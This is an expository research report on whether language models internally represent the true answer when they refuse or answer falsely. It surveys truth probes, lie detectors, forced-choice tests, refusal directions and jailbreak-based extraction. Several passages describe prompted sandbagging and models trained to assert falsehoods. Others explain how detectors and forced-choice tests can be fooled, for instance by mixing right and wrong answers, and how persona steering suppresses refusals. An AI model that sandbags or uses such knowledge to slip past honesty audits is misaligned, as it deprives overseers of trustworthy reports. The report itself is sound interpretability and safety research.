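# Whether a language model must represent the true answer in order to refuse or falsify it

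## The question, and how researchers look for an answer inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numerical weights set by training on a very large body of writing. Companies train such models further to act as assistants, which sometimes decline to answer a question or give a false answer. Researchers who work on honesty and safety want to know what happens inside a model in these cases, especially whether it represented the correct answer.

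Suppose we ask three language models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. One declines to help, another outputs "I don't know", and the third outputs "Sydney". A person who deliberately names the wrong capital has usually thought of the right one, but a model may give any of these responses without first arriving at "Canberra". The wording of a request may be enough to trigger a refusal, and a model may output "Sydney" simply because text about Australia mentions Sydney so often. Researchers can't tell from the response alone whether the model arrived at the right answer first, so they have to examine its computation.

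In this report, a refusal is any response that declines to answer, whether because the model treats the request as improper or because it lacks the answer. Falsification means giving a false answer to a question that calls for a true one, whatever the cause. The true answer is the correct one. For questions with no fact of the matter, the model's answer to a neutral version of the question serves as a substitute.

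If a model always represents the true answer internally, an auditor could build a lie detector that reads out that answer and compares it with the output. This would not work when a model falsifies an answer without computing the true one.

### How a model retrieves a fact

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there:

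vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution

This running sum is the residual stream. Researchers call the vectors in it activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

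Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). By their account, a model would complete "The capital of Australia is" in three steps. First, MLPs in the early layers add many attributes associated with the country to the vector for the token "Australia". Next, information about the relation, "capital of", moves to the last position in the sentence. Finally, in the upper layers, attention at that position uses the relation to extract one attribute, "Canberra", from the vector for "Australia".

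Geva and colleagues found evidence for this by disabling parts of the model. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut it by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens at earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. When they switched off early MLPs instead, the share of subject-related words they could read from the subject's vector fell by about 88%.

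In the same experiments, just before extraction, the attribute that the model went on to output ranked on average about 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. So reading the word "Australia" probably loads a lot of information about Australia into the activations, whatever the model then outputs, but the capital does not stand out until the model extracts it. If a response never triggers that extraction, "Canberra" might remain one weak association among hundreds.

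That last step is an inference. Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their experiments do not cover cases where a model refuses or gives a false answer. The mechanism also varies. They detected attention extracting the answer in 68% of GPT-2's queries, while *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that MLPs play a prominent part in extraction in two multilingual models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes wider research suggesting that models add factual knowledge at many points across the network.

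### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, g is a fixed function and the researcher fits W and b. To look for truth, the researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false, records the activations and trains the probe to predict which statements are true. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations contain information that separates true from false, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

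A second weakness of probes is that a large one may "learn the task" itself, in the phrase of *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), in which case its success reveals little about the model. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. They also commonly assume that a linear probe picks out features the model uses, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists this among the field's assumptions and warns that some of these have better support than others.

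The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a vector h from a middle layer by the model's output matrix, which the model itself applies only at the end, to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. If "Canberra" topped the ranking at a middle layer in a run that ended in "Sydney", that would be strong evidence that the answer was present at that layer. A ranking without "Canberra" near the top would be much weaker evidence that it was absent. As *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains, training does not normally make middle layers readable in this way, so their vectors often don't match what the output matrix expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) addresses this mismatch by training a small translator for each layer.

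Other methods change the model's computation. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see how the model behaves without it, as in the blocking experiments on GPT-2. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on the removed part, but not what information that part carried.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", for which the right continuation is FALSE. They ran a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved its activations, and inserted them one at a time into the Chicago run. If an insertion pushed the output towards TRUE, the verdict depended on something in that activation. The effect stood out at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the final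 position in the prompt. Patching does not show what information an activation carries. The activations at the city's name, for example, most likely encode only which city the sentence mentions. Marks and Tegmark thought the model probably represented the statement's truth at the end of the statement.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether its behaviour changes as expected. Marks and Tegmark took the average activation for true statements about cities, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the resulting direction while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. When they also used negated statements to compute the direction, it scored 0.85 in the 13B model. But a direction that separated probable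 from improbable text, computed from a dataset that had nothing to do with facts, scored 0.70. Probes along that second direction were poor at telling true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it steered so well. Steering therefore shows that adding a direction changes the output, but not that the direction represents what the researcher named it after, or that the model's activations move along it without steering.

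### Stored, present and used

The claim that "the model had the true answer" can mean three things. The true answer is *stored* if the model would produce it under some other prompt, which means its weights hold the information needed to produce it. It is *present* if a researcher can read it from the model's activations during the run in which the model refuses or falsifies it. It is *used* if changing its representation in that run changes the refusal or the falsehood.

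Evidence that a model stores the answer is the easiest to get and the easiest to overinterpret. Suppose a model outputs "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Canberra" when a user rewords the question. The second run has its own activations, so it shows that the model can compute the answer, but not whether it did so in the first run. Ablation leaves a similar uncertainty. Researchers can remove a chat model's refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose presence makes the model refuse. If the model then answers "Canberra", it may have already retrieved the answer when it refused, or the refusal may have prevented the retrieval.

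In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked chat models questions that the models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They obtained numerical answers using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusals. Most of these questions have no trustworthy correct figure, so they used the jailbroken number as the target. They then trained linear probes to predict it from activations recorded while the model read the harmless sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the jailbroken numbers was above 0.8.

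This is an impressive result about what the models store, but it doesn't yet show that the answer is present when a model refuses, because the probes read a run that contained no question and no refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman also allow that the models may be making up a number in response to the jailbreak rather than revealing one they already held. Consistent with that possibility, probes on the activations of the jailbreak prompts themselves mostly did better than probes on the harmless sentence.

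They also claim that models actively use the information, citing a correlation between the probes' values and the models' choices when a prompt asks which of two countries or occupations ranks higher on some attribute. This evidence does not meet the standard above, because nobody altered the trace to see whether the choices changed. The choices were also comparisons, which the models again made only under a jailbreak, so they do not show whether the refusal depended on the refused number.

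Even within a single run, a model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Marks and Tegmark fitted two kinds of linear probe to their cities data, one by logistic regression and one by the difference of averages. The two were about equally accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either. But in the 13B model, steering along the difference of averages scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse, while steering along the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19.

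Finally, a probe may detect something correlated with the answer rather than the answer itself. A probe that detected only close association with Australia would separate "Canberra" from "Paris" but not from "Sydney", which is the distinction that matters.

### Early claims that models hold truths they do not output

The best-known papers behind the tempting inference date from 2022 and 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should register whether a sentence is true, because that affects what comes next. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while text that follows the true version is likely to move on to other planets. To test this, they wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained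 a small neural network on the model's activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) later gave the argument some mathematical support by showing that, in a simplified model, a direction for truth arises because detecting a true sentence lets the model sharpen its prediction of what comes next.

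The title of the 2023 paper overstates what the experiment showed. The classifier judged complete statements, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model registering a sentence as false afterwards does not mean it could have avoided writing it. A model commits to each word as it writes, so after "Pluto is the smallest" it has few correct ways to finish the sentence. A classifier of this kind might well flag "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false, but that would not show that the model represented "Canberra" before it wrote "Sydney".

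Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifiers on a larger model and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy had been about 82% on the scientific facts, but it fell to about 40% or lower on their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to between 53% and 60%. The classifiers had found something that tracked truth in plain affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

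Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It then fits a probe p that assigns each version a probability of being true, by minimising

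[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to one. The second penalises a probe that puts both near one half. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features inside a model other than truth would satisfy both conditions. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. In the test most relevant to hidden answers, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have still represented true answers when it output false ones. However, this evidence comes from a single model, since the misleading questions had little effect on most of the others, and several of the ten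 datasets asked about the sentiment or topic of a passage that the model had just read.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can meet both demands without tracking truth. It can use any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, outputting h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The two probabilities add up to one, so the first term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too, and the probe gets a perfect score. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed". When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice,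 the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The sentiment of the review was still present in the activations but less prominent. These methods find the most prominent feature, which may not be what the model would answer.

Shortly before Farquhar and colleagues published their results, Marks and Tegmark addressed the failure of truth probes on negated statements. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements, included negations, and checked that their probes did not merely track probable text. The check is somewhat informative because probable text can be false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish vocabulary. This is the best early evidence that models represent something like truth in general, but Marks and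 Tegmark grant that statements this simple cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". *Truth is Universal* later reported 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier that also handled negation.

More recent work has narrowed these claims again. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction for truth shifts with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt, and that probes can do no better than chance on statements that require counting over a list of more than two items. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and found that many of the eight probes they tested were unreliable on the resulting falsehoods. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models that had learned in training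 to assert the opposite of the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

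## What refusing and answering falsely each require

Current detectors cannot establish whether a model represented the true answer, so it helps to ask how much information about that answer is needed to refuse or answer falsely. We can work out the minimum without an experiment, because it is the same whether the response comes from a person, a model or a rolled die.

### Declining to answer

A receptionist told not to discuss salaries can refuse to answer questions about the director's pay without knowing what the director earns, because she only has to recognise the topic. Likewise, a model can refuse a request for instructions to make a nerve agent based on the request's subject and wording, without working out the chemistry. It may work out some of the chemistry anyway, but the refusal is not evidence that it did.

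Refusing does require some knowledge of the answer when the rule for refusing depends on the answer. Suppose the receptionist may discuss salaries under 100,000 but not higher ones. She then needs at least a rough idea of the figure before she can decide, and anyone who knows the rule can infer from her refusal that the salary is high. A refusal that depends only on the question reveals nothing about the salary, since she would have refused whatever the figure was. This suggests testing a model by asking many questions of the same kind whose true answers differ, and seeing whether its refusals vary with the answers or depend only on the kind of question.

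Saying "I don't know" depends on the responder as well as the question, but it doesn't require the true answer. Most people can tell at once that they don't know a stranger's phone number, because the name is unfamiliar. If they search their memory first, they still don't find the number. Someone feigning ignorance is more likely to have the true answer in mind, but a suspect who has decided to reply "I don't remember" to every question doesn't need to recall the relevant detail each time.

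### Lying and bullshitting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A refusal is therefore not a lie, because it does not state an answer. A feigned "I don't know" is a lie about the speaker's own knowledge. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers now deny that a liar must intend to deceive. That dispute affects whether a model counts as lying, particularly when a user has asked it for a wrong answer and nobody intends the user to believe it. It matters less here, because the intention to deceive does not determine how much of the truth the speaker needs to represent.

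Under the traditional definition of lying, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta thinks his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins but tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there. Ibbieta has lied under this definition, even though his statement was true.

Ibbieta had a view about where Gris was, but the definition of lying does not require one. If he had believed only that Gris had left the cemetery that morning, and had no idea where he went, the same statement would still have been a lie. Someone who remembers only that Sydney is not the capital of Australia can lie by saying that it is, without having heard of Canberra. Believing a statement false is the same as having a view about the right answer only when there are two possible answers.

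Some philosophers require even less for a statement to be a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson holds that a liar need only lack the belief that the statement is true, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, something they are agnostic about.

Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, seems to require more. He writes that to invent a lie at all, the liar "must think he knows what is true". If this means knowing the right answer, it is too strong, as the altered Gris story shows. It may mean only that the liar thinks he knows his statement is false, which Frankfurt also calls indispensable. His claim is more plausible for *effective* lies, which a liar has to design under the guidance of the truth. A lie inserts one falsehood at one point in a system of beliefs, and the surrounding truths limit what will fit.

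Frankfurt's bullshitter need not believe that his statement is true or that it is false. He hides the fact that he doesn't care which it is, and the statement may be true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think him a patriot and does not care whether his history is right.

Unlike the orator, a program that continues text may have no purpose. The liar, the agnostic, the bullshitter and the mistaken person could all answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, but only some kinds of liar need to have had Canberra in mind.

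### How little information a wrong answer needs

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a question has K options, each equally likely to be right, an observer who has not seen the response has log₂K bits of uncertainty about which one is right.

Now suppose that a responder always avoids the right option, and that the observer knows this. Seeing the response rules out one option and leaves K − 1. The remaining uncertainty is at most log₂(K − 1) bits, and it reaches that maximum when the remaining options are equally likely. The response must therefore carry at least

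log₂K − log₂(K − 1) = log₂(K/(K − 1)) bits

about the right answer. A response can't carry information that the responder never had, so this is also the least that the responder needs per question. Always choosing the right option takes the full log₂K bits.

| Options (K) | Bits needed to be always wrong | Bits needed to be always right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 6.64 |

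With two options, avoiding the right one takes as much information as choosing it. With four, a model needs only enough information to rule out one randomly selected wrong option. It could give that option every time and never be right, but it would have no information about which of the other three was correct, so nobody could read the right answer out of it.

Few responders are wrong every time. Let a be the share of questions answered correctly. After seeing a response, the observer is unsure whether it is right, an uncertainty of H(a) = −a log₂a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits. When it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − a of cases, the right answer could be any of K − 1 others. Subtracting both from the starting uncertainty gives the minimum:

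log₂K − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1)

This is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With four options, a responder who gets 10% right needs at least 2 − 0.469 − 1.426, or about 0.10 bits per question. A responder who gets 90% right needs at least 1.37 bits. At 25%, the score expected from guessing, the minimum is zero.

Open questions are even easier to answer falsely, because nearly every possible answer is wrong. A program that answers every question about a capital by picking at random from the world's roughly 195 capitals will be wrong about 99.5% of the time, despite containing no information about which city belongs to which country.

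These are minimums, so a model may still retrieve "Canberra" in full before it outputs something else.

### The forced-choice test

Forensic psychologists face a similar problem with suspects who claim to have forgotten a crime. One of their methods is a forced-choice test, also called symptom validity testing. The psychologist asks about details that only the police and the culprit should know, and offers a right and a wrong option for each. A suspect who has no memory of the crime must guess, and should get about half of the answers right. Someone who feigns amnesia tends to avoid the right options and may score well below half, which is unlikely unless they know the right answers.

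Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes Randy, a 29-year-old man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and claimed to remember nothing of it. He got 14 of 20 two-choice questions wrong, including whether he had stabbed her once in the chest and twice in the neck or the other way round. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong just under 6% of the time. Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues (2019), in *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, recount the earlier case of a man charged with murdering his wife. He tried to learn 20 words and recalled four unaided, but picked out only three when each appeared beside a wrong alternative. Someone guessing would do that badly about once in 780 attempts.

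The arithmetic carries over to a model and a multiple-choice exam. On 40 questions with four options each, guessing gives 10 right on average. The probability of 2 or fewer is

0.75⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.25 × 0.75³⁹ + 780 × 0.25² × 0.75³⁸ ≈ 0.001

A score that low is strong evidence against guessing. The test becomes weaker as the number of options grows, which corresponds to the falling numbers in the table. With 100 options, a guesser would get none of the 40 questions right about two times in three, and equally strong evidence would require nearly 700 questions with no right answers.

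The test also misses many feigners. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that it detects 40% to 60% of feigners in laboratory studies and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Around 45% to 50% of feigners guess how the test works and deliberately mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores near chance. *Resistance to coaching in forced choice testing* (2018) found that the test loses validity when examinees learn the reasoning behind it. A score at chance therefore does not show that a person, or a model, lacks the answers. Models may also learn from published descriptions of the test. A related method, the Concealed Information Test, is used to detect a distinctive reaction to the right option instead of a pattern of choices, and researchers have tried this method on models too.

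### Scoring below chance without the answer

Jelicic goes from "a guesser would score this low less than 6% of the time" to "there is a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine". The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose half of feigners score as low as Randy did. If half of amnesia claims are genuine, about 10% of people with such scores really have amnesia. If four in five claims are genuine, about 32% do. Similarly, when a model scores 2 out of 40, 0.001 is the probability of such a score if the model was guessing. We still need to consider how likely it was beforehand that the model would guess, and what else could have produced the score.

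A score below chance can also result from badly chosen wrong options. The calculation assumes that the options look equally good to someone who doesn't know the answer. Suppose an exam on the capitals of Australia, Turkey, Brazil, Canada and similar countries includes Sydney, Istanbul, Rio de Janeiro and Toronto among the wrong options. A model that picks the city it associates most strongly with each country will often be wrong. If it picks the popular wrong city 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options, it will get under 7% right. On 40 questions, it will score 2 or fewer about half the time, while random guessing would score that low about once in a thousand exams.

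This is consistent with the information bound. The model's answers carry information about the right ones because they reliably differ from them. But part of that information came from the exam's writer, who chose Sydney because it is a tempting mistake. The bound measures how closely responses track the truth, not whether anything in the model represents a belief about which option is right.

Forensic psychologists guard against this by trying their questions on outsiders. Jelicic had ten forensic psychologists choose the more plausible option in each of 25 questions, and dropped the five whose options were not equally plausible. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) tested students who pretended not to attend their own college. They first gave 115 candidate questions to 20 people from outside the college, and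 kept only the questions that 30% to 70% of them answered correctly. An exam for models needs a similar pilot, perhaps on weaker models that lack the relevant facts but have learned the same popular associations.

A model can also score below chance by recognising a bad option without knowing the right one. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models ten-option exam questions in four subjects. In economics, Qwen-2.5-7B got 54.6% right when asked to answer normally, but only 2.4% when told to pick the option least likely to be correct, far below the 10% expected from guessing. If the right answer was equally likely to be in any position, the normal score required at least 0.89 bits of information about the right answer per question, and the low score only about 0.065. Qwen had much of the knowledge needed to do well, but it could have followed the instruction to pick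 the least likely option by spotting one clearly wrong option among the ten. Cacioli therefore treats below-chance scores as consistent with knowing the right answer and avoiding it, but not as proof.

A model can also lower its score without avoiding the right answers. When Cacioli told three models to "deliberately underperform", or sandbag, none fell significantly below chance in any subject. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse than normal but still better than guessing. To find out how Llama's score fell, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options so that each answer moved to a different letter. Llama kept favouring the same letters, choosing E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after.

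So Llama lowered its score mainly by favouring a position. After the rotation it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3% when it was at A. If only the letter had mattered, it would have picked E about half the time whether or not E was correct. The 72.1% suggests that the right answer still drew Llama towards an option, whereas the forced-choice test looks for avoidance of the right answer. This result comes from one small model under one blunt instruction, and Cacioli expects that more capable models may avoid the content of right answers instead.

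### Falsehoods that need more of the truth

Some patterns of false answers, such as a precise score above chance, are harder to produce without information about the true answers. Suppose a model that could get 90% right on a four-option exam aims for 60%. It needs a good deal of information about the answers to get that many right, and some idea of its own accuracy to land on the target. But it could reach 60% by answering about 54% of the questions normally and guessing at random on the rest, so it wouldn't need the true answers to the questions it deliberately gave up on.

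Keeping a lie consistent is also demanding. After answering "Sydney", a liar may be asked where Australia's parliament sits or how far the capital is from Melbourne. He has to falsify any answer that would expose the lie but can answer other questions truthfully, which is the sort of constraint Frankfurt had in mind. Consistency alone is weak evidence that he knows the true answer, since a person who sincerely thinks Sydney is the capital will also place the parliament there. The evidence is stronger if his answers are false only where the truth would expose the lie, and become truthful again once the lie no longer matters.

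Answering falsely most clearly requires information about the true answer when the false answer is reliably close to it. Suppose the true answer is one of 100 equally likely years, and a responder is always wrong but never by more than two years. Each response leaves at most four possible years, so it carries at least log₂(100/4), or 4.64 bits, of information about the true answer. Being wrong every time requires only 0.0145 bits, and giving the exact year requires 6.64. A responder who reliably misses by a year or two must therefore have most of the information needed to give the exact year.

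This works for dates and quantities because we can measure how close a wrong answer is. It is harder with cities because association with Australia is enough to produce "Sydney", even though it looks like a near miss for Canberra.

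## Refusing a harmful request

Researchers have altered chat models' activations and learned a good deal about what makes the models refuse harmful requests. They know much less about what else the activations contain during a refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Later work has revised their conclusions but still uses their method. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its activations at the tokens just after the instruction. These tokens are fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the model processes them last before it responds. For each layer and each marker, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means:

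r = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless instructions

This gave many candidate directions. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusals on another 32 instructions of each kind while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Arditi and colleagues then tested this refusal direction, r, on new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. They refused far fewer when the researchers removed the component along r from their activations. Adding r made models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B normally listed benefits such as flexibility and less back pain. With r added, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

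Gemma could answer the yoga question, and the answer is harmless. Adding the direction produced both the refusal and the reason Gemma gave for it. The same direction controlled refusals on many unrelated subjects, so it can't encode the answer to any one request.

The models refused almost all of the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction, a difference of means, could have represented the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or both.

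### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harmfulness from refusal by comparing harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused with ordinary cases. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model's response did not match. Activations at the last marker before the response grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

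A model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, perhaps because the wording resembles that of harmful requests. It can also accept a request that it represents as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests but still represented them as almost as harmful as before.

Zhao and colleagues computed one direction from each position. In Llama-3-8B, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models they tested. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2-7B.

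The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can both cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which they should have opposite effects. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, they instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The correct answer here is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", as if it now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

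With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. These results suggest that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies the request and the refusal direction mostly promotes negative replies. Neither effect requires the model to represent the information the user asked for.

### When harmfulness does not lead to refusal

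Two papers from June 2026 describe further cases in which a model represents a request as harmful, or forms a signal to refuse it, but does not refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of these requests in ten languages common online, but only 43.9% in six languages rare online. The models seldom refused harmless requests in any language.

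One explanation is that the models understand the rarer languages too poorly to tell that a request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues tested this by computing a direction from the ten common languages and measuring how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Their measure was the probability that a random harmful request scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. It was above 0.85 for most languages, even in several cases where the model usually complied with harmful requests. But harmful requests in the rarer languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, although the models still complied with some requests.

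Aziz and colleagues call this a harmfulness direction, but they computed it much as Arditi and colleagues computed theirs, from the final token of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations at the end of the prompt mainly reflect refusal. The lower scores may therefore show a refusal signal too weak to take effect, rather than a clear judgement of harm that the model fails to act on. In either case, the models had some information about harmfulness.

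Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a model's persona can also block refusals. They computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. This reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from 97.4% to 1.6%, but also left more than half of its responses incoherent or only partly usable.

To check that the persona was responsible, they removed its direction again. Removing it at the layer where they had added it brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is unsurprising because it mostly cancels their own intervention. In a better test, they removed it two layers later, after the model had had a chance to process it, and refusals returned to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at that layer left refusals at 1.6%.

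Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction. Adding it before the persona had almost no effect, but adding it at two later layers raised refusals to 65.5%. They conclude that the persona stops the refusal signal from reaching the output, rather than stopping it from forming. The evidence for this is weaker, because adding the direction early in their other model, Qwen2.5-7B, reduced refusals further, so the early addition may itself cause a problem. They also imposed the persona artificially, which shows that a persona can block refusals but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

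All these experiments changed how a model treated the request or what role it played, and this changed its refusals. None of the mechanisms takes the answer as an input, but the experiments don't rule out some influence from it, because none of them varied the true answer while keeping the kind of question the same.

The layers involved also suggest that refusal can begin before a model retrieves an answer. Aziz and colleagues found that removing their direction reduced refusals most at layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Geva and colleagues found that attention extracts facts in the upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and a model could still extract an answer in its upper layers after the refusal signal has formed.

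### Numbers that models decline to give

A model might represent the answer even if its refusal doesn't depend on it. The main evidence comes from Shrivastava and Holtzman, whose probes predicted the numbers models gave when jailbroken, using activations on a neutral sentence that did little more than name a country or occupation. They tested three models, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B, on 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Averaged over all questions, the models refused 63% of the time when asked directly.

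For Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three models, most of the correlations between the probes' predictions and the numbers the model gave when jailbroken were around 0.7, and some were above 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 means that the probe accounts for about half of the variation in those numbers, and 0.9 means about four fifths. The smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. The probes worked best for countries, then occupations, and much less well for political leaders and invented people.

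The jailbroken numbers are the model's own answers and may be wrong. One of the jailbreaks produced a number every time, even for people who do not exist, so getting a number out of a model is no evidence that it represented one beforehand. The results were weaker for invented people, as we would expect if the model makes up those numbers on the spot and bases its numbers for countries on something it learned.

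Shrivastava and Holtzman found further support for this in base models, which have not yet been trained to behave as assistants. Base models don't refuse, so no jailbreak was necessary. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained a probe on a base model's activations and its direct answers, then applied it to the activations of the chat version. On many questions, it predicted the numbers the chat model gave when jailbroken about as well as a probe trained on the chat model itself. It often failed where the chat model's own probe had also done poorly, especially on questions about political leaders and invented people.

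This makes it less likely that the jailbreak created the numbers from nothing, because the probe was not trained on jailbroken answers. It also suggests that refusal training leaves much of the underlying information in place, but it does not show that the information takes the form of the number the model refused to give.

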